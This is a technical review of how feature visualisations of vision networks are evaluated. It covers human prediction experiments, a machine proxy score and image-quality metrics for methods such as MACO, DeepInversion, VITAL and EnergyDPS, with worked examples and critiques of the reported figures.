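On a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%, natural exemplars score between 68% and 84% when people see the full set of references, and synthetic images score between 30% and 64%. The ranking is the same every time, but the results for synthetic images vary too much to treat 82% accuracy as the measure of the method's informativeness. Expertise alone can't explain the drop in accuracy from 82% to 72%, since experts and lay people scored alike in the second experiment. The experiments also differed in the units tested and the amount of practice.

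The ranking for an individual unit can also be the reverse of the average ranking. For one unit in the first experiment, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic images, while nine did with photographs. For another unit it was the other way round. With only ten answers per unit, some of this is noise, but anyone interested in a particular unit has a reason to look at both kinds of image.

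### Matching photographs with photographs

Natural exemplars have an advantage in this task because the query images are also photographs, and the activating one comes from the same end of the activation range as the references. A participant may just match one woodland scene with nine others.

Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images, so predicting responses to natural images is the right thing to test. They add that advocates of synthetic images see the images' independence from the dataset as a strength, because it should show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If so, that independence should have helped people predict the unit's responses in this test, but it didn't.

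The reply is a good defence of the task's relevance, but it doesn't establish that the natural exemplars show people what *causes* the activation. In Molnar's example of the dog with the tennis ball, a participant who sees another dog with a ball among the query photographs will choose correctly without learning whether the dog or the ball activates the unit.

The synthetic images also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the natural exemplars did. The researchers tried stopping the optimisation as soon as an image activated the unit as strongly as a photograph did, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything. Optimised images seem to need those extreme activations to be recognisable.

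### Which part of the photograph matters?

The 2021 study by Zimmermann and colleagues grew out of comments from reviewers and audiences on this point. In its main experiment, participants see a photograph that strongly activates a unit, along with two copies, each with a different part hidden by a square. They have to choose the copy that activates the unit more strongly.

Suppose the unit responds to dogs' heads and the photograph shows a dog with a ball. Covering the head should lower the activation a lot, and covering the ball should hardly change it. Someone who has learned from the reference images that the unit responds to heads will choose the copy with the visible head. Synthetic images should do well here, because optimisation doesn't favour adding a ball that doesn't raise the activation.

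The squares were 90 pixels wide, which is 40% of the width of the image, and had the average colour of the pixels they covered. The researchers tried every position and kept the two that left the activation highest and lowest. Each crowd worker saw one of five kinds of reference:

- nine synthetic images
- nine natural exemplars
- five natural exemplars and four synthetic images
- nine natural exemplars, blurred except for the square that matters most to the unit
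- no reference images

The experiment covered 18 units, with ten sets of query images for each. The researchers tested 323 crowd workers and analysed data from 50 in each condition. The exclusion criteria, which they had set in advance, included needing more than five attempts at the practice trials, failing more than one of three obvious check trials, always clicking on the same side, and rushing through the instructions.

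Accuracy was 67 ± 4% with synthetic images (68% in the abstract), 66% to 67% with the other three kinds of image, and 60 ± 3% with no reference images. Only the condition without images differed significantly from the others. The study's two lead authors also took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the crowd.

The baseline here is therefore 60% rather than 50%. The researchers calculated how well simple guessing strategies would do. Always choosing the copy in which the most prominent object is less covered gives 63%, averaged over three people who labelled the trials. Choosing the copy whose square hides the more uniform area, such as blue sky, also gives 63%. Pooling the three labellers' votes on the prominent object gives 70%, which is more than the crowd workers achieved with any visualisation. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets three people's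 combined judgement against one person's, but it suggests that much of the participants' success had little to do with the visualisations.

In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose measuring an explanation's usefulness as the number of correct predictions people make with it minus the number they make without it. By that measure, synthetic images improved predictions by about seven points in the occlusion task, compared with roughly 32 when experts chose between two photographs in the laboratory. Both experiments used the same network and visualisation method, so how much a picture helps depends heavily on the question people have to answer with it.

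### Why the natural exemplars lost their lead

Noise is a possible explanation but fits the numbers poorly. When crowd workers chose between two photographs, natural exemplars raised their accuracy 34 points above guessing and synthetic images raised it 15 points, a ratio of about 2.3. In the occlusion task, synthetic images raised accuracy seven points above what people achieved without pictures. At the same ratio, natural exemplars would have added about 16 points and brought accuracy to 76%. The observed accuracy of 66% to 67% is well below that, with margins of error of three to five points.

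A likelier explanation is that much of the lead came from general resemblance, though the researchers did not test this. Natural exemplars share backgrounds, colours and accompanying objects with the query photograph that activates the unit, which helps people pick it out when the other photograph is quite different. In the occlusion task, both copies come from one photograph and resemble the references about equally, so it only helps to know which part of the photograph matters to the unit.

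Blurring all but the relevant part of the natural exemplars made no difference, which suggests that people's difficulty isn't only in telling which part counts. They apparently also struggle to recognise the same thing in a new photograph, or to judge which of two large, possibly overlapping squares hides more of it. Accuracy tended to be higher when the activations of the two copies were further apart, so some trials were probably close to unanswerable.

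Covering the photographs does not seem to have disrupted the network's classifications. In 97.8% of cases, its five most likely classes for the covered image overlapped with those for the original. The references also rarely belonged to the same class as the query photograph, so participants could not simply have been sorting images by class.

The result still counts against synthetic images. Their main claimed advantage over photographs is that they isolate the cause of an activation, yet they did no better in a test of this. The test is coarse, since one large square can't separate an eye from the face around it. A finer intervention might favour synthetic images, but until someone runs one, the claim lacks experimental support.

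### Nine networks and harder questions

All of these experiments used Inception V1 (GoogLeNet), a 2014 network on which Olah and colleagues had tuned their method. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the choice between two photographs on nine networks. They ranged in size from Inception V1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and included two vision transformers, two networks trained on 400 million images instead of about one million, and a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input.

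For the main comparison, the researchers drew 84 random units from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. In total, the researchers collected 133,310 answers on 767 units and discarded the 43% that failed a quality check, which left 76,000. Some of the discarded answers came from people who had taken part twice, but other checks required people to solve easy trials correctly, so the published accuracies come from attentive people who are reasonably good at the task. This selection probably affects the absolute accuracies more than the ranking of methods.

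There were two reasons to expect larger networks or larger training sets to help. Earlier work had found that networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, so their units might respond to things people recognise. A network with more units could also give each feature its own unit, with less need for superposition.

Neither expectation held. With natural exemplars, people predicted correctly about 80% of the time for most networks, and few of the differences between networks were significant. Units in the modern designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, were somewhat less predictable than those in Inception V1. Networks that classified images more accurately, or made decisions more like people's, did not have more predictable units. The researchers had planned the study to detect differences of ten percentage points, the smallest they considered relevant in practice,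 so it could have missed smaller ones.

The experiment shows that scale did not help, but it doesn't explain why. The researchers conclude that predictable units have to be an explicit aim. That seems right, because ordinary training rewards correct classification, and a network can classify equally well whether or not its units make sense to people. A larger network may use its extra units to represent more features instead of separating the ones already in superposition, but the study didn't measure this.

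Synthetic images were less helpful than natural exemplars for every network on which the researchers tested them. Settings tuned for Inception V1 did not transfer to other networks, so to keep the comparison fair, the researchers searched for suitable settings unit by unit and made sure that each synthetic image activated its unit at least as strongly as the best photograph. This took between two and 90 minutes for each batch of images. They did not test synthetic images on the vision transformers. The usual procedure produced incoherent pictures for those networks, and the researchers distrusted a published alternative because one of its steps adds so much noise that it amounts to a random search.

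The Tübingen experiments also provide little evidence about other ways of making synthetic images, because they all used the 2017 method or a version of it, and none used an image generator. Synthetic images were substantially more helpful for the ResNet-50 trained to resist malicious changes than for the ordinary ResNet-50, which suggests that better synthetic images could score higher, although they were still far less helpful than natural exemplars. Newer methods such as VITAL have been tested in their developers' own user studies.

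For almost all the networks, participants shown natural exemplars were right more often when they felt sure. With synthetic images, this was true for two networks at most. Someone who interprets synthetic images without checking against real activations therefore has little idea which interpretations to trust.

#### Away from the extremes

A more serious limitation is that the query photographs come from the ends of the activation range. In the first laboratory experiment, the activating query photograph ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000 by activation. Borowski and colleagues chose such images to measure the best performance the visualisations allow. But people who want to understand a network will mostly see photographs that fall between these extremes.

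Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2023 with two versions of ResNet-50. They kept the same reference images but chose query photographs with less extreme activations. In the easiest version, the activating photograph ranked around 200th in a training set of about a million images. In the next, it came from the 99th percentile, or roughly 10,000th place, so it still activated the unit more than 99% of photographs do. But accuracy with natural exemplars fell sharply, and accuracy with synthetic images was close to guessing. Accuracy with natural exemplars fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the researchers did not test synthetic images.

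The dog-car unit shows how this can happen. The references and the most extreme query photographs would all show dogs, so a participant could score perfectly without suspecting that the unit also responds to cars. At lower activations, the activating photograph may be a car, and nine reference pictures of dogs would not help the participant identify it.

The researchers considered a version of this objection. If a unit's activations formed separate peaks, harder queries might come from a different peak than the references, which would make the test unfair. They plotted the activations of 15 units in GoogLeNet and found a single smooth hump for each. But a single hump does not rule out two kinds of input. Suppose that activations for dogs average 0.8 and those for cars 0.7, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that both are equally common. Two bell curves of equal width and height merge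 into one hump when their centres are less than two standard deviations apart. These centres are only one standard deviation apart, so the plot would not reveal the two groups.

Despite the collapse, the earlier comparisons still hold for extreme photographs, where natural exemplars help people more than this kind of synthetic image. But a score of 92% does not mean that people understand 92% of what a unit does, and both methods are much less informative for ordinary photographs than you would expect from the headline figures.

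### Replacing the participant

The 2023 study cost about 12,000 dollars and covered a few dozen units in each network. A program that answers like a person would remove that limit. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, built one on DreamSim, an existing image-similarity measure that its developers had adjusted to match human judgements. The program receives the same references and query photographs as a participant, with no access to the network, and matches each query to a set of references.

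Call the activating references E⁺, the low references E⁻, the activating query photograph q⁺ and the other one q⁻. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a photograph q and the images in the set E. The program computes

D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·D))

D is large when the activating photograph is more similar to the activating references, relative to the other references, than the other photograph is. The second line converts D into a probability p of choosing correctly, and α sets how quickly p rises with D. When D is zero, p is 0.5, the same as guessing. The unit's *machine interpretability score* is the average of p over 20 sets of images.

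For example, suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.60 to the activating references and 0.30 to the low ones, and q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. Then D = 0.30 − (−0.10) = 0.40, and with α = 6.25, p is 0.92. The paper gives α as 0.16, or 1/6.25. Multiplying by 0.16 could never raise p above about 0.65, because similarities of this kind lie between −1 and 1. The paper reports scores of 0.99, so the program presumably divides by 0.16. Anyone reproducing the score would need to check this in the published code.

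The scores agree closely with human accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98 across 14 experimental conditions from the 2023 study. Part of that correlation probably comes from the harder versions of the task, which lower both human and program scores, since the nine networks by themselves differed little. The correlation for individual units is more informative. It was 0.80, and noise in the human scores, each based on about 30 answers, would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. The researchers used human answers only to set α, and they used only the answers for 5% of the units.

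They also made predictions in advance. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest, and tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on high-scoring units, worst on low-scoring ones, and in between on random units. The correlation between machine scores and human performance on the new units was 0.85.

Zimmermann and colleagues used this program to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Networks that classify more accurately tended to have lower scores, which strengthens the 2023 finding that better classification does not bring more predictable units. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's project page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), estimates that doing the same with people would cost around a billion dollars. It also reports that the average score of one ResNet-50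 rose steeply during the first pass through the training images, then fell steadily over the remaining 99 passes while accuracy improved.

These results come from natural exemplars and extreme query photographs, so they have the same limits as that test. A high score means that a unit's most activating photographs look alike and differ from its least activating ones. Dreyer and colleagues' clarity score also relies on the similarity of top photographs, but it doesn't test prediction because it uses neither new photographs nor the least activating ones as references. The 2024 paper suggests that researchers could train networks to raise the machine score. However, a network trained this way could learn units whose extreme photographs are easy to tell apart but whose responses to ordinary photographs are as hard to predict as before.

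### Predicting without understanding

People may predict a unit's response correctly without understanding the unit, and DreamSim's success bears on this doubt about the whole approach. The program has no description of the unit and no information about what a dog or a wheel is for. It only compares pictures, yet it reproduces the pattern of human success almost as well as is possible given the noise. Choosing the right photograph therefore requires no more than a good sense of visual resemblance.

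People may still be doing something else as well. Participants in the first experiments mentioned colours, edges, repeated patterns and small objects, and most changed their strategy as they went along. But Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants found the right answer, and couldn't tell how the participants had done it. It is hard to count an answer as evidence of understanding when even the experimenters can't see why it is right.

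Failure on a prediction test is easier to interpret than success. Someone who understood what activates a unit on photographs should be able to say which of two photographs activates it more, at least when the difference is large and visible. If people study a set of visualisations and then do no better than guessing, they haven't gained that understanding from them. Prediction is therefore a better test for rejecting visualisations than for certifying them, and the poor results away from the extremes of a unit's response are stronger evidence than the good results at the extremes. Experiments in which crowd workers search for a planted trigger come closer to testing understanding, because the researchers know what there is to find.

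Prediction has nevertheless become a common criterion outside these experiments, usually with a machine making the predictions. Gu and colleagues' test on bird photographs has the same basic design as the first Tübingen task, and low-activation photographs helped the machine too. For language models, Zhang and Wang trace the practice to a system that OpenAI introduced in 2023, in which GPT-4 reads a description of a unit and simulates its activations. They report that a later system, Delphi, cut the cost about 150-fold by using open models and asking them only to detect which texts activate the unit. Researchers also score such descriptions for precision (the share of the inputs they pick out that activate the unit) and recall (the share of the activating inputs that they pick out).

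A machine reader may fail where a person would succeed, or use a cue that no person would notice. The DreamSim score can be trusted to some extent because its developers compared it with thousands of human answers and then tested its predictions on new participants. Other machine readers need a similar comparison before anyone treats their accuracy as a measure of what people would learn from the same pictures.

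## Scoring the images for realism, recognisability and cost

Scoring a synthetic image directly is quicker than running a prediction test, which needs new photographs with recorded activations and a person or machine to choose between them. A program can measure how closely thousands of synthetic images resemble photographs, or check whether another network can identify what they show. Developers use such scores mostly for output units, where the target seems obvious, since an image made for the husky unit ought to look like a husky.

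### MACO and its three scores

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) introduced a method, MACO, and three scores that they call the first attempt at a systematic evaluation of feature visualisation. They started from the problem that Olah and colleagues' wave-based method gave unreadable images on large modern networks. When they averaged the waves in such images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, they found far more energy in the fine waves than photographs have. They didn't see this excess with older networks such as VGG.

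Each wave in an image has a magnitude *r*, which sets its strength, and a phase *φ*, which sets where its crests fall. An edge appears where the crests of many waves line up, so the phases carry most of the shapes. Experiments on human vision also suggest that people are more sensitive to differences in phase than in magnitude. MACO therefore takes the magnitudes from the average of many photographs, keeps them fixed, and lets the gradient change only the phases:

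x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)), with φ chosen to maximise the average of a(τ(x))

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels, and τ is a random crop of about a quarter of the image with a little added noise. MACO halves the number of values to optimise and has no penalty weight to tune. It also averages the gradients over the run to make a transparency mask, which hides the regions that mattered little to the optimisation.

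Fel and colleagues scored 500 images per method, each made for one ImageNet class:

- *Plausibility* is the distance from the image to photographs of its class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. Lower is better.
- *Fréchet inception distance* (FID) compares the whole set of synthetic images with a set of photographs. Lower is better.
- *Transferability* is the share of images that a different classifier assigns to the intended class. Fel and colleagues used six other classifiers.

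FID passes both sets of images through a network, traditionally Inception v3, and records a list of numbers (features) for each image. It then compares the averages m and the covariance matrices C, which describe how the features vary and vary together:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the feature averages 10 for photographs with a standard deviation of 2, and 13 for synthetic images with a standard deviation of 1, FID is 3² + 1² = 10. A value of 0 means that the averages and covariances match. FID compares only the sets, so a value of 0 doesn't mean that each image is good. If the comparison pools all classes, a method that drew perfect tabby cats for "husky" and perfect huskies for "tabby" would score as well as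 one that drew the right animal for each class.

MACO did better than the wave-based (Fourier) method on all three scores. The transfer figures below are averages over the six classifiers.

| Network | Plausibility: Fourier / MACO | FID: Fourier / MACO | Transfer: Fourier / MACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1815 / 1473 | 250 / 231 | 40% / 81% |
| ViT | 1817 / 1097 | 258 / 242 | 40% / 64% |
| ResNetV2 | 1837 / 1248 | 318 / 313 | 38% / 91% |

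The size of MACO's lead depends heavily on the score used. For ResNetV2, MACO more than doubled the transfer rate but lowered FID by less than 2%. FID is also unreliable here, because Inception v3's usual feature vector has 2,048 entries and 500 images are too few to determine a covariance matrix that large.

Fel and colleagues removed MACO's parts one by one, and their results suggest that the fixed magnitudes are not solely responsible for its better scores. On FlexiViT, MACO without its random crops and noise had an FID of 324.5, slightly worse than the Fourier method's 312.5 without its own transformations, though its plausibility score was somewhat better (707 against 736). MACO's FID improved greatly only with the crops and noise, which also reduced the class unit's output from 11.7 to about 5.

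Fel and colleagues excluded methods with learned image generators from the comparison. A generator forces its images to resemble photographs, so such a method would inevitably get a better FID, whatever its images revealed about the network. This is a good reason, but it also applies to methods without generators. MACO has a small advantage of the same kind because it takes its magnitudes from photographs, and the methods that have since overtaken it take much more from them.

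### Matching the activations of real photographs

One of MACO's later rivals, DeepInversion, came from a different field. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Dreaming to Distill* to train a new network from an old one without access to the original photographs. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store the average and variance of every channel over the training data. DeepInversion optimises a whole batch of images at once, favouring images that are classified as intended and penalising differences between the batch's channel averages and variances and the stored ones.

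Yin and colleagues scored synthetic images by training a new network on them alone and measuring how well it classified real photographs, a test that requires no judgement of appearance. They made the images from a network with 95.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. A student network trained on images made without any constraint reached 13.6%, barely above guessing. The student's accuracy was 30.0% with hand-made penalties and 91.4% with DeepInversion. Taken together, the DeepInversion images must therefore contain most of what a network needs to tell the ten classes apart.

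The stored averages describe the entire training set, so they are hard to match when generating a single image. A batch of 64 different images can match them jointly, but one image of a husky would have to match the average of a thousand classes by itself. The method also needs batch normalisation, which vision transformers and ConvNeXt lack.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses real photographs as references instead of stored averages. For a class unit, the references are 50 random training photographs of the class. For an inner unit, the method cuts the training photographs into patches and takes the 50 that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph. It then adjusts the synthetic image until the values in each channel of several layers have the same distribution as in the references.

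Suppose a channel has only four positions. One reference photograph gives the values 0, 0, 1 and 5 in ascending order, and another gives 0, 1, 1 and 7. VITAL averages these rank by rank to get targets of 0, 0.5, 1 and 6. If the synthetic image gives 3, 6, 4 and 5, VITAL sorts these into 3, 4, 5 and 6 and compares them with the targets. The loss is the average squared difference, (3² + 3.5² + 4² + 0²)/4 ≈ 9.3. Following the gradient leaves the highest value unchanged and lowers the other three. This discourages the repeated eyes and wheels that fill many optimised images, because a photograph usually activates such a channel strongly in only a few places.

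The loss doesn't depend on where in the image the values occur, which probably explains some of the VITAL failures that Görgün and colleagues show. Objects with a complicated layout, such as ambulances and vacuum cleaners, come out badly, and a Persian cat has an unrealistic structure.

Matching alone would also copy things that often appear alongside what the unit detects. If a unit responds to ears and most of the reference patches contain grass, the synthetic image will contain grass too. For inner units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its *relevance*, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's output. It estimates this with layer-wise relevance propagation, a heatmap method that divides a unit's output among earlier units, layer by layer.

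For class units, Görgün and colleagues leave out the relevance weights by default. When they tried including the weights for agaric, a kind of mushroom, little remained in the image except the cap and the colour of its spore print. They describe the choice as a trade-off between images that people can understand and faithfulness to the network's exact reasoning. The comparison below uses images made without the weights.

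### Two winners on one network

Görgün and colleagues made images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, three times each, for five networks. Besides FID, they measured how often the target network itself assigned the image to the intended class, and how often CLIP did. CLIP is a separate model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. To name an image, it compares the image with sentences such as "a photo of a husky" for every class and picks the closest. None of the methods optimises anything in CLIP, so it is the most independent of the three judges. These are the results for ResNet50:

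| Images | Target network's accuracy | FID | CLIP's accuracy | CLIP on the floor-to-ceiling scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.30% | 422.44 | 6.73% | 0.10 |
| MACO | 29.43% | 360.74 | 12.87% | 0.19 |
| DeepInversion | 100.00% | 35.76 | 29.90% | 0.43 |
| VITAL | 99.90% | 58.79 | 66.62% | 0.96 |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.11% | 1 |

DeepInversion does best on the first two scores, and VITAL does best on the third by a wide margin. The last column rescales accuracy so that guessing among 1,000 classes (0.1%) is 0 and real photographs (69.11%) are 1. For VITAL this gives (66.62 − 0.1)/(69.11 − 0.1) = 0.96.

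The target network's accuracy separates the two older methods from the two newer ones but is of little use beyond that. DeepInversion optimises this classification directly. VITAL doesn't, but its result is almost as predictable. ResNet50 computes each class score as a weighted sum of the channel averages in its last block, and VITAL matches the values in that block to those of 50 husky photographs. If the match is good, each channel average equals its average over the photographs. So does each class score, which means the husky score will nearly always be the highest. An accuracy of 99.90% therefore confirms little more than that the optimisation worked.

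ResNet50 classifies 100% of DeepInversion's images correctly, but CLIP classifies only 29.90% correctly. Much of what ResNet50 uses to classify these images evidently doesn't help CLIP. With a batch size of one, DeepInversion's FID rises to 123.77 and CLIP's accuracy falls to 4.73%.

MACO's low scores need some caution, because a method's score can depend heavily on who runs it. In Fel and colleagues' own tests, six classifiers recognised MACO's ResNetV2 images 91% of the time on average, even though the images had not been optimised for them. In Görgün and colleagues' tests, ResNet50 recognised only 29% of the MACO images made for it. The two groups used different versions of ResNet, image sizes and optimisers, and it's hard to tell which of these differences matters most.

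Over the five networks, CLIP's accuracy was as follows:

| Target network | Fourier | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.73% | 12.87% | 29.90% | 66.62% | 69.11% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.77% | 7.20% | – | 63.53% | 65.66% |
| DenseNet121 | 4.87% | 9.33% | 10.00% | 58.70% | 70.64% |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.67% | 3.93% | – | 68.17% | 64.78% |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.30% | 17.53% | – | 55.97% | 65.83% |

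The photographs are ones that the target network had classified correctly, so their score varies from row to row. VITAL leads in every row, and for ViT-L-16 it also beats the photographs, with 1.05 on the scale, so photographs are not the ceiling for this score. A photograph may show the husky from behind, half hidden or next to a sledge. A VITAL image draws on what 50 photographs have in common, which makes it a clearer example of the class than many single photographs. A score above 1 doesn't mean that the image is more realistic than a photograph or describes the unit better. Görgün and colleagues admit that the images fall short of photographs and compare some of them to paintings by Édouard Manet.

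On the same scale, VITAL scores slightly lower on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, although CLIP recognised more of its CIFAR-10 images (78.30%, against 66.62% for ResNet50 on ImageNet). With ten classes, chance is 10%, and CLIP recognised 85.47% of photographs, so VITAL's share of the range between them is (78.30 − 10)/(85.47 − 10) = 0.90.

### Whose features does FID use?

The FID values in the main VITAL comparison vary widely between networks. VITAL gets 58.79 for ResNet50, 0.27 for DenseNet121 and 147.33 for ViT-L-32. According to the text, all of them use features from ResNet50. But the appendix gives two values for each method, one computed with ResNet50's features and one with the target network's, and the main comparison uses the second.

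These values can't be compared across rows, because FID depends on the scale of the features. In the earlier example with one feature, a network that outputs exactly twice the numbers for the same images would give (26 − 20)² + (4 − 2)² = 40 instead of 10. The choice of features can also change which method wins:

| Target network | Method | FID, target network's features | FID, ResNet50's features |
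|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | DeepInversion | 0.20 | 93.26 |
| DenseNet121 | VITAL | 0.27 | 79.40 |
| ViT-L-32 | Fourier | 1983.09 | 331.86 |
| ViT-L-32 | MACO | 2318.90 | 280.77 |

When DenseNet121 is the target network, DeepInversion scores higher if DenseNet121 also evaluates the images, but VITAL scores higher if ResNet50 evaluates them. The ResNet50 results lack this comparison because ResNet50 is both the target network and the only evaluator.

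That also means FID measures nearly the same thing that VITAL optimises. The score compares features from ResNet50's last block, and VITAL adjusts its images to match the activations in that block. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but argue that the gap is too large to dismiss, with VITAL "over an order of magnitude" better than other methods. In the values they print, VITAL's FID is between 6 and 16 times lower than MACO's. It is only 1.6 to 5.3 times lower when ResNet50 is used to score images for the other four networks, where VITAL did not optimise for the scoring network.

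When VITAL uses five reference photographs per class instead of 50, its FID for ResNet50 improves from 58.79 to 40.30, but CLIP's accuracy falls from 66.62% to 57.60%. The likely reason is that real photographs of a class vary, and FID penalises images that lack this variety. Images matched to the average of 50 photographs all end up near the centre of their class. With five references, the images keep more of the variety, but each is harder to recognise. CLIP's accuracy is therefore the more useful measure here for anyone who wants one clear picture of each unit.

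### Where the recognisable content comes from

A picture can be recognisable without being informative about the network, and none of these scores measures how informative it is. A method that ignored the network and returned a random photograph of a husky for the husky unit would score close to perfect on plausibility, FID and transferability, and as well as photographs do with CLIP.

VITAL's class images are close to this case. The default version, as Görgün and colleagues describe it, picks the reference images by their label and matches activations in the layers before the output. It never uses the weights of the husky unit itself, so replacing them with random numbers would leave the picture unchanged. The picture does depend on the rest of the network, since a layer that had lost all information about muzzles could hardly guide the optimisation towards one. The image is therefore evidence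 of what the earlier layers retain about husky photographs, but not of what the husky unit uses. For inner units, the relevance weights restore the connection between the image and the unit, at least as far as relevance propagation can be trusted.

Görgün and colleagues measured how much the references matter by adding 5, 10 and then 20 photographs from other classes to the reference set. CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.62% to 61.03%, 56.20% and 47.30%. The network was the same throughout, so the changes in the pictures came entirely from the photographs. The researchers nevertheless present the results as a sign of robustness, and even the lowest accuracy is well above those of the older methods. ResNet50's own accuracy stayed above 99.8%, which is another reason not to rely on that measure.

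Starting images and penalties can have a similar influence. In Szokalski and Modrzejewski's work on image generators, optimisation without a prepared starting picture always collapsed into noise. One feature otherwise produced human figures, but at one stage of the generation process it gave a plain image resembling the starting picture. For another feature, stronger transformations and a different penalty turned a muddy texture into a clean shape like a cable. The cable matched the feature's natural exemplars, so the change was probably an improvement, but a reader who saw only the finished picture couldn't know how much tuning it had needed.

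An unrecognisable picture can result from the network's features rather than a flaw in the method. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025) uses an image generator to reconstruct images from CLIP's internal features. Human ratings left room for improvement, which could mean that either the method or CLIP's features are imperfect. One reconstructed wolf had a body whose parts didn't fit together. If CLIP's features capture little about how a wolf's parts connect, as the paper suggests, that picture is accurate, and a more natural wolf would hide this gap.

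Fel and colleagues concede much of this. They write that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well, and that a picture may have to depart from the statistics of natural images to reveal a spurious feature, such as a watermark that a classifier relies on. They argue that each score is insufficient by itself but that the three together give a fuller assessment. This would be more convincing if the scores had different weaknesses, but all three favour images that resemble photographs of the class, so they would all penalise an accurate picture of the watermark.

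### Asking people

Görgün and colleagues defend VITAL in a similar way, arguing that the field lacks agreed measures. They therefore supplement their own with people's judgements from a three-part study of 58 volunteers.

In the first part, participants saw the name of each of ten classes and rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's image reflected it. In the second, they saw photographs that strongly activate each of ten inner units and rated how well the images by VITAL and MACO matched them. DeepInversion was left out of this part because it can't visualise inner units. In the third, participants described an unlabelled image in a word or short phrase, and a language model measured how similar the description was to the class name.

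VITAL got about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods in the first two parts. In the third part, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than the others', and its 5th percentile was about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

The third part is the most convincing because the participants had no hint. In the first part, as the researchers point out, the label reveals the answer. The second part has a less obvious problem, which is that participants judged how well each image of an inner unit matched highly activating photographs, and VITAL builds its images from patches of the same kind. MACO never has access to those photographs. A high rating therefore shows that VITAL reproduced its references well, which is what its loss function optimises for. Even so, participants had low confidence in some of ResNet50's inner-unit images.

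They also tested 90 inner units using scores from CoSy, a framework for grading verbal descriptions. In pairings with a unit's 50 top photographs, VITAL's images activated the unit more strongly 56% of the time, and MACO's only 26%. On this measure at least, VITAL's advantage for inner units doesn't depend on human judgement.

Two further studies used the Tübingen occlusion task, which shows people two partly covered copies of one photograph. Fel and colleagues tested 174 people on output units of three networks. People made significantly better choices with MACO's images than with the Fourier method's, which were not significantly better than no images. In this study, higher image scores did go together with better predictions. The transparency mask made no significant difference.

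Görgün and colleagues gave a similar task to 42 people:

| Images | Class units | Inner units |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 90.48% | 87.30% |
| MACO | 92.86% | 88.89% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| VITAL | 100% | 95.24% |

VITAL scores highest or ties for highest, but these results are weaker evidence than they seem. The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for class units and 126 for inner units. If those counts are right, VITAL led MACO by three errors on class units and eight on inner units, and the second difference falls just short of significance on a simple test. The questions were also much easier than in the original experiment, where accuracy with synthetic images was only 67%. The sample was small, with four class units and nine inner units, and no control group answered without seeing images, so we can't tell how far 87% is above the accuracy people would reach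 without them. The researchers acknowledge that their study designs are debatable and recommend larger groups.

### Comparing methods at equal activation

A method can make its images more natural by letting them activate the unit less, as the experiment with MACO's parts showed. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues in 2026 adjusted each method until its images activated a feature about as strongly as the top four photographs did. Their own method, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model to turn noise into an image step by step. At each step, it estimates what the finished image will look like and nudges it towards higher activation. They compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce strongly activating images.

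A fourth method, DEXTER, showed why it is important to check activation. It searches for a prompt made of ordinary words. For one feature, its best image had an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. Such an image may still be recognisable, so it could score well if recognisability were the only measure.

On 100 random features of a DINOv3 network, EnergyDPS had the best average on two automatic measures of image quality that need no reference photographs. It scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP, against 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer, and 6.78 on NRQM, against 4.49 for MACO and 6.75 for DiffExplainer. The paper's text describes the NRQM result as comparable to MACO's and higher than DiffExplainer's, but the averages show the reverse. Image-quality measures respond to blur and noise and don't take the feature into account, so they are an even weaker test of an explanation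 than CLIP's accuracy is.

In a blinded study, four people and two AI models looked at four images per feature, described what the images had in common, and rated how clear this was from 1 to 4. The paper gives human averages of 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. These figures match the averages for only the first three people. With all four, the averages are 2.88, 1.79 and 2.02, so EnergyDPS still scores highest, but MACO scores above DiffExplainer.

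The raters disagreed widely about how much better EnergyDPS was. One gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. A panel of four is too small to average out differences like that. The two AI models also ranked EnergyDPS first, but ranked different methods second.

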